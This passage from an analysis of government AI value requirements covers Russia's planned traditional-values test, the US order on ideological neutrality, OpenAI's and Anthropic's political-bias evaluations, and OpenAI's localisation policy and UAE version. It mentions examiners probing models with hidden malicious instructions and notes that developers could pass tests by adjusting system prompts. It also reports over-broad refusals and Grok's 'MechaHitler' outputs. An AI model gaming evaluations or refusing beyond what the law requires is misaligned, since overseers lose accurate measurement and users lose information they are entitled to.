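In late July and early August 2026, officials and companies discussed a test that several laboratories would run. SecurityLab's *Российским ИИ-моделям придется пройти тест на традиционные ценности ради господдержки* (2026), based on a report in the business daily Vedomosti, describes the steps. The developer would first assess its own model and submit the results, along with details of the model's architecture and filters. An accredited laboratory would review them, put test questions to the model and try to get around its restrictions with malicious instructions hidden in the input. A government commission would receive the laboratory's conclusion, and the Ministry of Digital Development would make the final decision.

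CNews's *Российские ИИ будут проверять на духовность и нравственность* (2026) reported an agreement that independent laboratories would do the testing, "not one appointed organisation". The draft decree of 30 November, however, names one organisation, the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences, and funds its work from the federal budget.

The independent channel TV Rain found the draft on the government's website and described it in *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026). A developer would have to disclose the model's architecture and number of parameters, confirm that its servers are in Russia, and give the institute unlimited access to the model's API. The institute would then give the model test tasks and score the answers against reference data, partly using AI models as judges. The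 ministry plans for the decree to take effect on 1 March 2027, but it could still change before then.

A single institute can apply the same standard to every model. Several laboratories might have scored the same answer differently, and developers could have looked for the most lenient laboratory. But different scores would also have shown where the values allow more than one reading. With one institute, only its interpretation of justice or historical memory counts, and a developer who thinks that interpretation too narrow cannot go to another examiner.

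Testing through the API is also limited because the answers the institute sees may already have been shaped by the developer's system prompt and filter. A developer might therefore pass by adjusting those without changing the model's parameters, unless the examiners also test the model without them. China's standard prevents this by measuring the output before any filtering. Allowing developers to pass this way could help pluralism, because they could offer the approved version to schools and a less restricted one to everyone else.

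### Yandex's proposal for a national benchmark

Yandex helped shape the idea of reference answers. In August 2026 it presented the government with a concept for a national benchmark, a standard set of tasks and reference answers for checking whether AI fits the country's laws and values. Argumenty Nedeli's *Нейросети пропустят через духовно-нравственный фильтр* (2026) describes a dispute about whether to publish it.

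The FSB, Russia's domestic security service, wanted to keep the questions secret so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. Industry representatives replied that developers release new versions every few weeks, and that retesting each one blind would multiply the time needed for a release. A proposed compromise would use an open benchmark for preliminary checks and a closed one for the final decision. The two would cover the same subjects with differently worded questions.

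The November draft provides for updating and publishing the test tasks at most once a year. Developers could then prepare for known questions, so a pass would be weaker evidence of how the model answers unexpected ones. Publication would also let minorities and dissenters see what the state asks about them. They would learn much more if they could also read the reference answers.

By the August meeting, nobody had settled who would write those answers. The industry suggested a joint commission of officials, companies and expert organisations. That would spread the power among more institutions, but the commission could still have no one to speak for Muslims in the North Caucasus or for opponents of the war. Yandex also had an interest in the outcome, since it was proposing the design of a test that its own model would probably have to pass.

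### How a reference answer narrows a value

A value such as "service to the Fatherland" is too general to determine which answers are acceptable, so someone has to write a test question and a reference answer. The question might be whether a young man whose religion forbids him to carry a weapon should do military service. One writer may answer that defending the country is every citizen's duty. Another may start from "human rights and freedoms" and answer that the man can apply for civilian service, which is a right under Russia's constitution. Both answers fit Decree 809, but if the benchmark contains only the first, a model that gives the second loses points.

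The scoring rule matters as much as the reference. Let s(a, r) be the judge's score for how well an answer a matches a reference r, from 0 to 1. With a single reference, s(a, r) is the whole result. If the benchmark holds k references, the examiner can take the best match or the average:

best match = max s(a, rᵢ)

coverage = (1/k) Σ s(a, rᵢ)

The judge checks whether the answer endorses the reference for the first two rules, and whether it explains the reference for coverage. The earlier invented example, in which A keeps conscription as it is, B allows civilian service and C abolishes conscription, illustrates this difference.

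| Scoring rule | Endorses A only | Endorses B only | Explains A, B and C without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reference A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Best match among A, B and C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coverage of A, B and C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Scoring against a single reference answer penalises both dissenting and balanced answers. A distributional model that matched the example's population would endorse A in 55 percent of its answers and score 0.55 on average, while a model that always endorsed A would score 1. Under the best-match rule both models would score 1, so the developer could keep the first model's varied answers without lowering its score. Only the coverage rule rewards Overton pluralism, in which a single answer presents the range of reasonable views.

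The instructions to the judge can make the first rule less strict. If an answer only has to mention A respectfully, one that sets out all three views passes. The ministry could therefore tell judges to check whether an answer explains the official view, rather than whether it endorses it. This would leave room for several views without changing the decree's list of values.

Testing for steerable pluralism would need separate tasks. The examiner would ask for the view of, say, a Buddhist pacifist and compare the answer with what Buddhist pacifists write. The August plan instead called for testers to look for ways around a model's restrictions. They could easily mistake a request to speak as an opponent of conscription for an attack and count a faithful answer as a failure.

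AI judges add some uncertainty. Yang and colleagues found that they often miss reframing, and judging whether an answer respects historical memory is probably at least as hard. A judge that compares wording with a reference answer may also mark down an answer that reports a dissenting view without endorsing it. SecurityLab reports that experts want fixed questions, reproducible results and rules for retesting after updates. These measures would make the scores more consistent but wouldn't broaden a narrow reference answer.

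### Russian models with Chinese foundations

Models with national status may include foreign open-source components, and Russian developers rely heavily on such components. Novaya Gazeta Europe, an exile newspaper, tested five leading Russian models and concluded in 2026 that all but GigaChat were built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to bne IntelliNews. The other four come from Yandex, T-Bank, the mobile operator MTS and the online retailer Wildberries. GigaChat's developers said that DeepSeek V3 had inspired their model.

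Yandex confirms in its documentation that it started one training process from the weights of Qwen-2.5-32B-base and trained its Alice AI model from those of Qwen3-235B, which took at most about a tenth of the time that training from scratch would have taken. A model that the Russian state certifies as conforming to Russian values may therefore be built on one whose training data a Chinese company chose.

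It is hard to say how much of the original model remains, because a base model lacks any restrictions that Chinese developers add in fine-tuning, and Yandex's later training can change its stances. But a test of Russian values would probably concentrate on Russian subjects, so examiners could miss an inherited tendency to call Taiwan an inalienable part of China. They could even approve of it, since Russia's government takes the same position.

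### The war, the opposition and sexual minorities

The test also checks whether a model conforms to Russian legislation, which is far more specific than Decree 809 on the most disputed subjects. In 2021, a Moscow court declared opposition leader Alexei Navalny's organisations extremist. Since March 2022, Russia has punished public statements that "discredit" its armed forces. Since December 2022, it has banned "propaganda of non-traditional sexual relations" to audiences of any age, and in 2023 the Supreme Court declared an "international LGBT movement" extremist.

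These laws limit what an official body could accept as a reference answer. A reference answer about the war in Ukraine could hardly include the argument that Russia's invasion is a crime, although some Russians believe this and have gone to prison for saying it. An answer about Navalny could give the dates of his campaigns and convictions but would probably leave out why his supporters trusted him. If a lesbian user asks whether two women can raise a child well, answering yes could count as propaganda, and the examiner would have a second reason to reject the answer under the value of "a strong family".

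Whether models refuse such questions or reframe them will depend partly on the reference answers. If a reference answer gives an official account of the war, a refusal won't match it, so developers who want to score well have a reason to train the model to repeat that account. If the reference answer is a polite refusal, the model will learn to decline. China's limit on refusals creates a similar incentive to reframe, though developers there write their own question banks.

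SecurityLab reports that the largest Russian companies already use tools to block forbidden requests and control their models' answers, and that the ministry wants to build on this experience. Developers have to take the speech laws into account whether or not they seek a status, so a Russian chatbot that never takes the test isn't necessarily more open about the war. The test could add pressure to give the state's answer on subjects where the law only forbids certain other answers, such as whether a family should have many children or how to judge the Soviet past.

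## The US order on ideological neutrality in government AI

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. It applies only to language models that federal agencies buy, so American companies may still offer the public a chatbot with any political slant. In China, officials must accept a model before a company can offer it to the public. The US order requires neutrality, but it also names one set of ideas as an example of what a neutral model must not favour. Over the next 15 months, officials turned the order into disclosure requirements and contract terms, some much milder than the original wording.

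### Two principles and one named dogma

The White House order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* allows agencies to buy only models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is missing or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the output unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

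DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion, a label for policies meant to help groups such as women and ethnic minorities. The order's opening section uses the term much more broadly. Its definition includes distorting facts about race or sex and discriminating on either ground, both of which people of most political views would object to. But it also includes using concepts such as "unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism", which many Americans consider accurate descriptions of their society.

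Suppose a user asks why Black households in the United States have less wealth on average than White ones. A full range of explanations would include past and present discrimination, differences in education and family structure, and economic policies that hurt poor households of every race. The order's two principles permit all three explanations. A vendor who reads the opening section as a guide to what officials dislike might weaken or omit the discrimination explanation, which would be reframing. The order's definitions don't cover DEI, so the vendor has to guess how much the opening section matters.

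### Room for steerable pluralism

The exception covers judgments "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". If a civil servant asks for a Marxist critique of the minimum wage, or a Catholic bishop's case against the death penalty, the user has prompted the judgment and the developer may let the model provide it. This is steerable pluralism, and the order permits it for any perspective, including DEI. The general requirement that models be neutral tools has no such exception, but arguing a case at the user's request is hardly manipulation.

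The second half of the exception apparently lets a developer build in a viewpoint that nobody requested, as long as users can easily see it. The order also instructs the government to accept disclosure of a system prompt, specifications or test results as a way to comply. A company could therefore sell an agency a model with a declared slant, though an agency would have little reason to buy one.

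The exception permits steering but does not require it. A model that refused to present a Marxist view, or caricatured it, would violate neither principle unless the developer had intended a partisan effect. The order likewise permits Overton pluralism but does not require it, because a model can stay neutral by declining to discuss the subject.

Distributional pluralism fits the order poorly. A developer who trained a model for it would be intentionally encoding judgments, and a user who saw only one answer couldn't tell that it came from a balanced set. But the ban covers only judgments encoded intentionally, so a developer could comply with it and still deliver a model with an unplanned slant, such as one that ordinary fine-tuning data can cause.

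### What vendors must disclose

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal spending and procurement, had 120 days to write guidance and issued it three weeks late, on 11 December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (memorandum M-26-04), by OMB director Vought (2025), repeated both principles but left out the words "such as DEI".

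Agencies must request four things from anyone selling them a language model:

- the policy on acceptable uses
- a model, system or data card, which summarises the training, known risks and test scores
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency may request more information if the planned use calls for it, such as when the public will talk to the model. It can ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of political bias tests. It can also ask whether the vendor changed the model to comply with another government's rules, which would reveal adaptations to Chinese or Russian value requirements. But the memorandum doesn't require anyone to publish this information, so minorities and outside researchers may never see it.

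Agencies should, "where practicable", avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. National security systems are exempt, as are models under a free open-source licence and tools that a contractor uses incidentally for administration. For image generators, agencies need to follow the guidance only where practicable. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) describes this as a notable concession, because the order itself criticised a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures.

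Every new contract for a language model must address compliance, and agencies should, where practicable, amend existing contracts before extending them. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract, and the order requires the vendor to pay for removing the model. Crowell & Moring also warns that vendors could be liable under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures and give staff a way to report biased answers. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

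The order sets no passing score, supplies no test questions and does not define what counts as dogma. A vendor that provides honest documentation has met most of the order's requirements, regardless of the model's output on abortion or policing.

### Contract clauses in 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other agencies use, wrote the most detailed terms and changed them twice. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March and was in some ways stricter than the order. It named DEI again and left out the order's exception for judgments that users prompt. Read literally, the draft could have counted against a developer who trained a model to argue any side on request. The government would also have tested models with benchmarks it could keep secret. The law firm Baker Botts warned that officials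 might treat a company's own tests for demographic bias as forbidden ideological content.

The June draft dropped the reference to DEI. But it required contractors to "ensure" compliance, while the March draft had required only commercial efforts, as Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) note in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The draft drew more than 75 comments. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) quotes a contractors' coalition as saying its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality", because many of them resell or operate models that other companies built. The software company Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

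GSA conceded most of these points. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final clause no longer bans partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its own regulations, which let it take effect on 19 October 2026, ahead of the formal rulemaking still to come.

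| Text | Duty concerning neutrality | Names DEI | How the government checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Agencies buy only models developed under both principles | Yes | Left to guidance |
| M-26-04, December 2025 | Contracts must address both principles | No | Vendors' documents and users' reports |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Commercial efforts to ensure compliance | Yes | Its own benchmarks, which it may keep secret |
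| GSA draft, June 2026 | Ensure compliance | No | Its own benchmarks, revealed only if it acts on them |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity | No | Automated assessments, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |

The word "unsolicited" in the last cell of the table has roughly the effect of the order's exception, since it exempts arguments that the user requested. But the clause doesn't define "ideological", and the government may suspend use of a model at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, fears that officials could label some content ideological and refuse to work with its maker. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology still sees some room for political pressure but considers the pared-back clause much less harmful than the drafts (both quoted in Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

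The Pentagon has stayed closer to the order. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a 20 October memorandum with templates for choosing disclosure requirements, instructing bidders and writing the principles into contracts. Compliance is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the language to the risk of a purchase. A company that sells to both the Army and a civilian agency may therefore have to make different contractual commitments about the same model.

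No agency appears to have ended a contract because a model wasn't neutral, but the GSA clause has been in force only since October. Shortly before the March draft, the government had what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls a "very public breakup with Anthropic". That dispute was about Anthropic's limits on military use of its models, not neutrality, but it showed other vendors that the government will drop a major supplier.

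### Whether neutrality counts as a stated value

The order qualifies as a value requirement, since it makes two stated values, truthfulness and neutrality, a condition of purchase.

Neutrality still involves values, because a developer has to decide which questions are open to dispute and which have a correct answer, and that decision favours some people over others. For example, a user who believes that sex is fixed at birth and one who believes that gender is a matter of identity won't agree on how a neutral answer should refer to a transgender woman. The order takes a position on some of these questions by naming DEI as a dogma.

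The order is still a weak value requirement. It doesn't bind services for the public, vendors can comply largely by disclosing documents, and GSA has removed most of the language on ideology from its current clause. The Pentagon's templates now reflect the original policy better than GSA's contracts do.

### Removing a bias or imposing one

The administration argues that developers had already imposed values on users and that the order removes those values. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) mentions a model that altered the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the country's founders because its developer had trained it to put diversity first. It also mentions a model whose output said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. If an agency's staff rely on such a model for research or letters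 to the public, taxpayers are funding political views they did not choose.

These anecdotes show that the problem existed but not how common it was. Better evidence comes from the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors, who found that users overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. This finding supports the claim that many people don't feel represented by these models. It doesn't prove that the models are slanted, since a correct answer can seem partisan to someone who dislikes it.

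Critics say the order is itself partisan. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in a news report reposted by Jewish World Review, said that it excludes certain left-leaning views and no right-leaning ones. Jain suspects that officials would regard any information about transgender care as "woke". The Brennan Center's *How Trump’s AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) predicted that companies would have to conform to the administration's ideology. On the political right, the free-market think tank R Street warned of government overreach.

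M-26-04 and GSA's final clause omit DEI, which partly answers this criticism because neither text gives officials a list of suspect ideas. However, the order remains in force, and a vendor's lawyers will read it alongside the contract.

The other fear is that vendors will change the product everyone uses. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) called the government "tech's biggest buyer". That gives companies a reason to please it even in products it doesn't buy. Whether they do so depends largely on the cost of keeping a separate government version, which also matters to the courts.

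### The government as buyer and as regulator

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from abridging freedom of speech. It probably protects a model's answers, either as the company's speech or as speech that users have a right to receive. If Congress banned all chatbots from defending DEI, it would be regulating private speech by viewpoint, which courts almost never allow. The government has far more freedom when it acts as a buyer.

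The US government may decide what its money pays for. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let it fund family planning services while refusing to fund those that discussed abortion. But in a 2013 case brought by the Alliance for Open Society International, the Court ruled that the government couldn't make funding for groups fighting HIV/AIDS conditional on a pledge against prostitution, because the pledge would have controlled what the groups said outside the funded programme. An agency also may not drop a contractor for criticising officials.

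In *Evaluating the “Woke AI” Executive Order*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2025) argues that the order is closer to *Rust*, because its principles describe a product that the government wants to buy and leave the vendor free to sell anything else to other customers. Rozenshtein thinks the best counterargument is that vendors may not have this freedom in practice. If a company can't afford to maintain two models, a condition on the government's version also determines what the public gets, and the case begins to resemble the pledge.

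Rozenshtein replies that the order targets judgments that developers add on purpose, mostly in fine-tuning, and that a company can fine-tune one base model differently for different customers, though doing so is not trivial. He adds that the order accepts disclosure as compliance, so a vendor may not need to change the model.

The second reply depends on how agencies behave. GSA's March draft would have undermined it, because a vendor can't satisfy a secret benchmark by publishing a system prompt. M-26-04 and the October clause make a successful challenge to the policy as a whole less likely, though a challenge to a single decision is easier to imagine. If an agency suspended a model days after the company's chief executive criticised the president, the company could argue retaliation, but the agency's right to suspend at any time would make the motive hard to prove.

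The First Amendment limits what the government can do to a developer. It does not give a religious minority or a small political party a right to have its views included in the answers of a private company's model, so a company that chooses to leave those views out does not violate the Constitution.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure neutrality

OpenAI published a political bias test in October 2025, and Anthropic published one in November. Both tests use AI models as graders, but they measure different faults.

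OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, drawn from the platforms of the major US parties and from cultural issues such as parenting. Each topic has five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. In one question on immigration, the user asks why the country funds "racist border militarization". In another, the user complains of an invasion and asks why the military isn't at the border.

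The grader, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another when the user didn't ask for a one-sided answer
- refusing a political question without good reason

Penalizing the fourth fault favors Overton pluralism, and the exception for one-sided requests protects steerable pluralism much as the executive order does. Penalizing the third works against distributional pluralism, since a model that voiced each view in proportion to how many people hold it would be stating opinions in every answer. Penalizing the fifth means a model can't score well by declining to talk about politics, which the order doesn't address.

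OpenAI gives worst-case bias scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says that the GPT-5 models show about 30 percent less bias than these predecessors. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity also scored above zero. Charged questions produced moderate bias, and strongly liberal ones produced more than strongly conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. The rate among political answers could be much higher, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in a hundred were political, 0.01 percent of all answers could be 1 percent of the political ones.

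Anthropic's test uses pairs of prompts that argue from opposite sides, and the grader judges whether both get an equally good answer. Stephen's Lighthouse's *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests* gives the size as 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. The test also measures how often answers acknowledge opposing perspectives and how often the model refuses. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) lists the scores for even-handedness:

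| Model | Developer | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 97% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 95% each |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 89% |
| Llama 4 | Meta | 66% |

The order of the top models in this ranking means little. If the score is the share of pairs that passed, chance alone could move a result of 95 percent by about one point in either direction, and by more if pairs on the same topic tend to pass or fail together. The gap between Llama 4 and the other models is too large to be chance, but it depends partly on the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, and Anthropic had GPT-5 repeat it on 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user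 had asked.

Both companies used their own models to grade their own models, and all the scores are for 2025 models that newer ones have since replaced. The scores can't show whether the models agencies buy today are more or less balanced.

There is less evidence for xAI, the company behind Grok. Rozenshtein notes that it publishes Grok's system prompts, as Anthropic does for Claude, which is one form of disclosure the order accepts. Grok 4 also scored well on Anthropic's test. Yet around the time of the order, Grok had been calling itself "MechaHitler" in its responses, and the order's list of bad examples omits this episode. A test of paired political prompts isn't designed to catch such behaviour, so a high score doesn't rule it out.

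### Views outside the two-party contest

Suppose a company wants to drill for oil next to a Native American reservation. A liberal prompt might give climate change as a reason to oppose drilling, and a conservative one might give jobs and cheap energy as reasons to support it. Many members of the tribe may hold a third view, that the tribe should decide whether to allow the drilling.

Let q(L), q(K) and q(T) be the quality of a model's answers for the liberal, conservative and tribal positions, each from 0 to 1. A paired test checks whether the first two are about equal:

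gap = |q(L) − q(K)|

The formula omits the tribal position. A model that scores 0.9 on the liberal position, 0.9 on the conservative one and 0 on the tribal one has a gap of zero, and so does a model that scores 0.9 on all three. Adding more pairs of liberal and conservative prompts wouldn't help, because those pairs also omit the tribal position.

The omission could count under OpenAI's fourth fault, which covers any missing legitimate viewpoint. But the grader would have to identify the tribe's view as missing, and it works from questions arranged on a single scale from liberal to conservative. That scale also cannot represent people who combine positions from both ends, such as a churchgoer who opposes abortion and wants a larger welfare state.

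A test built around the parties' main disputes can also miss issues that matter intensely to a small community but appear in neither party's platform. Some Amish people, for example, object on religious grounds to photographs on identity cards, and such a test is unlikely to cover this. OpenAI's cultural topics widen the range, but the company chose them itself and began with American English.

A Democrat and a Republican could therefore both be satisfied with a model that never mentions the tribe or the Amish. The order has the same limit, because "nonpartisan" means not favoring a party, which does little for people whose views no major party represents.

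### Whether the order changed any models

There is no good evidence that the order changed how companies trained their models, but the timing of their announcements suggests that political pressure gave them a reason to advertise their neutrality. The two companies published their tests within four months of the order, which a report carried by MarketBeat called the first explicit attempt by the US government to shape the ideological behaviour of AI. Fortune presented Anthropic's announcement in the context of the administration's campaign against "woke AI".

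For the same reason, GPT-5's lower bias score is weak evidence of the order's influence. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about two weeks after the signing, when most of its training must have been complete. OpenAI presents the evaluation as the result of months of work on its own principles. Companies could also have anticipated the order, since Trump's allies had complained about "woke" chatbots for years. Any such influence would be even harder to separate from commercial motives, because companies risk losing customers who dislike a chatbot's politics whether or not they have a federal contract.

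The order could also make the models that agencies use more neutral without changing public products. Hall and coauthors found that a small change to the prompt made many models seem more neutral to users. A vendor could add such an instruction to the version it sells to agencies and leave the public chatbot unchanged. Tests of the public version would then show no change, and only someone with access to the government's version could measure the order's effect.

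## Adapting a model to another country

A company can make a separate version of its model for another country, just as an American vendor can make one for federal agencies. OpenAI keeps the parameters of the models behind ChatGPT secret, so a government that wants its own restrictions trained into them needs the company's help. Open-weight models can be retrained without their maker's help, and developers outside China have retrained several Chinese models to discuss subjects that the originals avoided.

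### OpenAI's rules for local versions

OpenAI set out its policy in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* on 6 February 2026. Governments had told the company they wanted "sovereign AI they can build with us", not just a translated product. Under the policy, a local version of ChatGPT may change the language or tone of an answer but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If local law forces OpenAI to leave something out, it must state in the answer what type of information is missing and why. OpenAI also promises to label any information it adds.

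These promises build on OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave. The version of 27 October 2025 ranks rules by authority. Nobody can override root rules, and only OpenAI can change system rules. Users and developers can explicitly override user-level defaults, and context alone is enough to override guidelines. A local version of ChatGPT may override only guidelines, "except as it relates to legal compliance".

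Two of the user-level defaults come close to forms of pluralism. On disputed questions, the model should give the strongest arguments for each significant view, with more space for views that are more widely accepted and better supported by evidence. This resembles Overton pluralism, though a small minority's view may get only a sentence. The model should also generally argue for any point on a spectrum of opinion when a user asks, which is steerable pluralism.

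The main example for the rule that no topic is off limits is a question about Tiananmen Square, where refusing to answer and describing the square as a tourist would see it both count as failures. The rule is only a guideline, so its rank would allow a local version to drop it. But another principle treats refusing to discuss controversial topics as a way of steering users, so OpenAI would find it hard to justify a local taboo that the law didn't require.

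Value requirements would therefore enter ChatGPT mainly through the exception for legal compliance. Suppose a country makes it illegal to advocate abolishing conscription. The local version could explain the arguments for keeping it and for civilian service, then say that it had left out part of the answer because of the law. The user wouldn't learn the abolitionists' argument but would know that something was missing. A law requiring ChatGPT to present conscription as the only correct policy would be harder to accommodate. OpenAI could label the added statement but could hardly claim that the balance of the answer was unchanged.

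### Who the promises cover

Many of these commitments apply only to products that OpenAI supplies directly to consumers. OpenAI encourages, but does not require, developers who use its API and administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow them.

| Change | ChatGPT for consumers | API products and organisations' subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Local language or tone | Allowed | Allowed |
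| Omitting what local law forbids | Allowed, with a notice in the answer | Allowed, notice encouraged |
| Taking one political side by default | Not allowed, unless the law can compel it | Allowed, within OpenAI's usage policies |
| Persecution, mass surveillance or large-scale manipulation | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The Spec illustrates the third row with a developer who instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. Under the Spec, the model should comply, although the user may not know about the instruction. A ministry that ran its own chatbot could presumably give it a similar instruction about the ministry's policies.

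OpenAI's pilot project in Estonia may also belong in the right-hand column. It adapts ChatGPT Edu, the edition for schools and universities, to the local curriculum and teaching methods. The change seems mild, and it could help pupils who are poorly served by a model trained mostly on American material. But Estonia is moving its Russian-language schools to teaching in Estonian, and a Russian-speaking pupil might ask ChatGPT whether that is fair. A version that closely followed official school material could explain the government's reasons much better than the parents' objections.

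In March 2026 OpenAI described a further commitment never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. The wording doesn't mention fine-tuning, which can change a model's stance just as effectively. For consumers, the localisation policy also covers fine-tuning, because it limits the result whatever method is used.

OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI wants models to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He found the basic prohibitions unchanged and the order of authority essentially the same, so the distinctions in the table should still hold.

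Two changes could nevertheless matter abroad. According to Mowshowitz, the description of root rules now puts more emphasis on not violating "applicable laws". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) also mentions a new default of following relevant social norms. In a country where people rarely criticise the ruler in public, a model might treat silence about the ruler's faults as such a norm. Under the new Spec, models should also strengthen people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, which supports answering questions about those faults. How OpenAI's models resolve this conflict will affect dissenters more than how either principle is worded.

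### The version for the United Arab Emirates

On the day OpenAI published its localisation policy, the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an AI group based in Abu Dhabi, to develop a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*).

OpenAI officials told Semafor that the fine-tuned version was for the UAE government to use. Unnamed people familiar with the project expected it to speak the local Arabic dialect and to accommodate the country's political outlook and speech restrictions. One unnamed person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. That is evidence of what the UAE wanted, but not of what OpenAI agreed to build, and the two sides were still working out the details.

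The global ChatGPT is to remain available in the UAE, with changes only where Emirati law prohibits content, and users will see a notice when this happens. Albergotti gives the example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where someone who asks about gay rights might be told that the request violates the law. The notice makes the refusal visible, but the refusal in this example would cover more than the ban does, because asking about gay rights isn't promoting anything. A cautious filter could also block a factual history of the subject.

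The Spec's looser rules for organisations probably apply to the government version. A civil servant who uses it to draft a press release in the official tone is doing ordinary press work. The same model on a public website would be more troubling, because residents who came to renew a permit might get the monarchy's view of a strike without knowing that anyone had chosen it for them. OpenAI bars manipulation and the erosion of "participation in civic processes" in every product, but it also decides what counts as either.

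OpenAI has commercial reasons to accommodate the UAE. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who chairs G42, is the UAE president's brother and the national security adviser. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and Albergotti suggests that Abu Dhabi could be important again as OpenAI seeks another $50 billion. These ties don't prove that OpenAI has relaxed its rules for the UAE.

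Even a developer that adapts a model faithfully to a country has to decide whose views count as local. Foreigners make up roughly nine in ten residents of the UAE, and many of them are workers from South Asia. A model that spoke Emirati Arabic and reflected the monarchy's outlook would suit a small part of the population. The global version might be more useful to a Nepali builder who wanted to know how to challenge an employer over unpaid wages.

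Cooperation between OpenAI and the Emirati authorities has since grown. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi and OpenAI reached a series of agreements on 2 November, after the emirate's crown prince met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) reports that a senior official said the partnership began in early 2026. The emirate plans to add AI agents to its government workforce and cut processing times from days to minutes. These plans make the models' political behaviour more important, but they aren't evidence of how the models behave.

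Nobody appears to have published a test of the Emirati version. Researchers could check the consumer promises fairly easily by asking ChatGPT the same questions from Abu Dhabi and London and comparing the answers. Any omission without a notice would break the policy. The government's version would be much harder to examine without its cooperation.

### Local partners and staying out

Albergotti notes that Facebook, Google and Apple have long had to censor content to operate legally in some countries. A chatbot is harder to adapt than a social network because its answers vary and users can sometimes get around its restrictions through prompting.

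A company can avoid adapting its own model by using a local partner's. Apple chose Alibaba as its partner for AI features on iPhones in mainland China. China's filing rules make such arrangements attractive, because an application that directly calls a model already on file needs only a local registration. The foreign company doesn't have to train its own model to pass the Chinese tests, and its product stays the same elsewhere. Its Chinese customers, however, get the partner's restrictions, and some may wrongly assume that a foreign brand's product is less restricted.

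OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China. Staying out spares a company from censoring its own model and from the criticism that would follow. But it does little for Chinese users who want another view, because their only lawful options are still the approved services. They might learn more from a censored ChatGPT that disclosed its omissions than from having no ChatGPT. However, Chinese regulators would have to tolerate a notice in every affected answer, and these notices would draw attention to the censorship.

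In the UAE, OpenAI combined two approaches by building a local version of its model with a local partner, G42. The Emirati government gets a stronger model than it could build alone, and G42 gets a say in how the model responds.

### Perplexity's retraining of DeepSeek-R1

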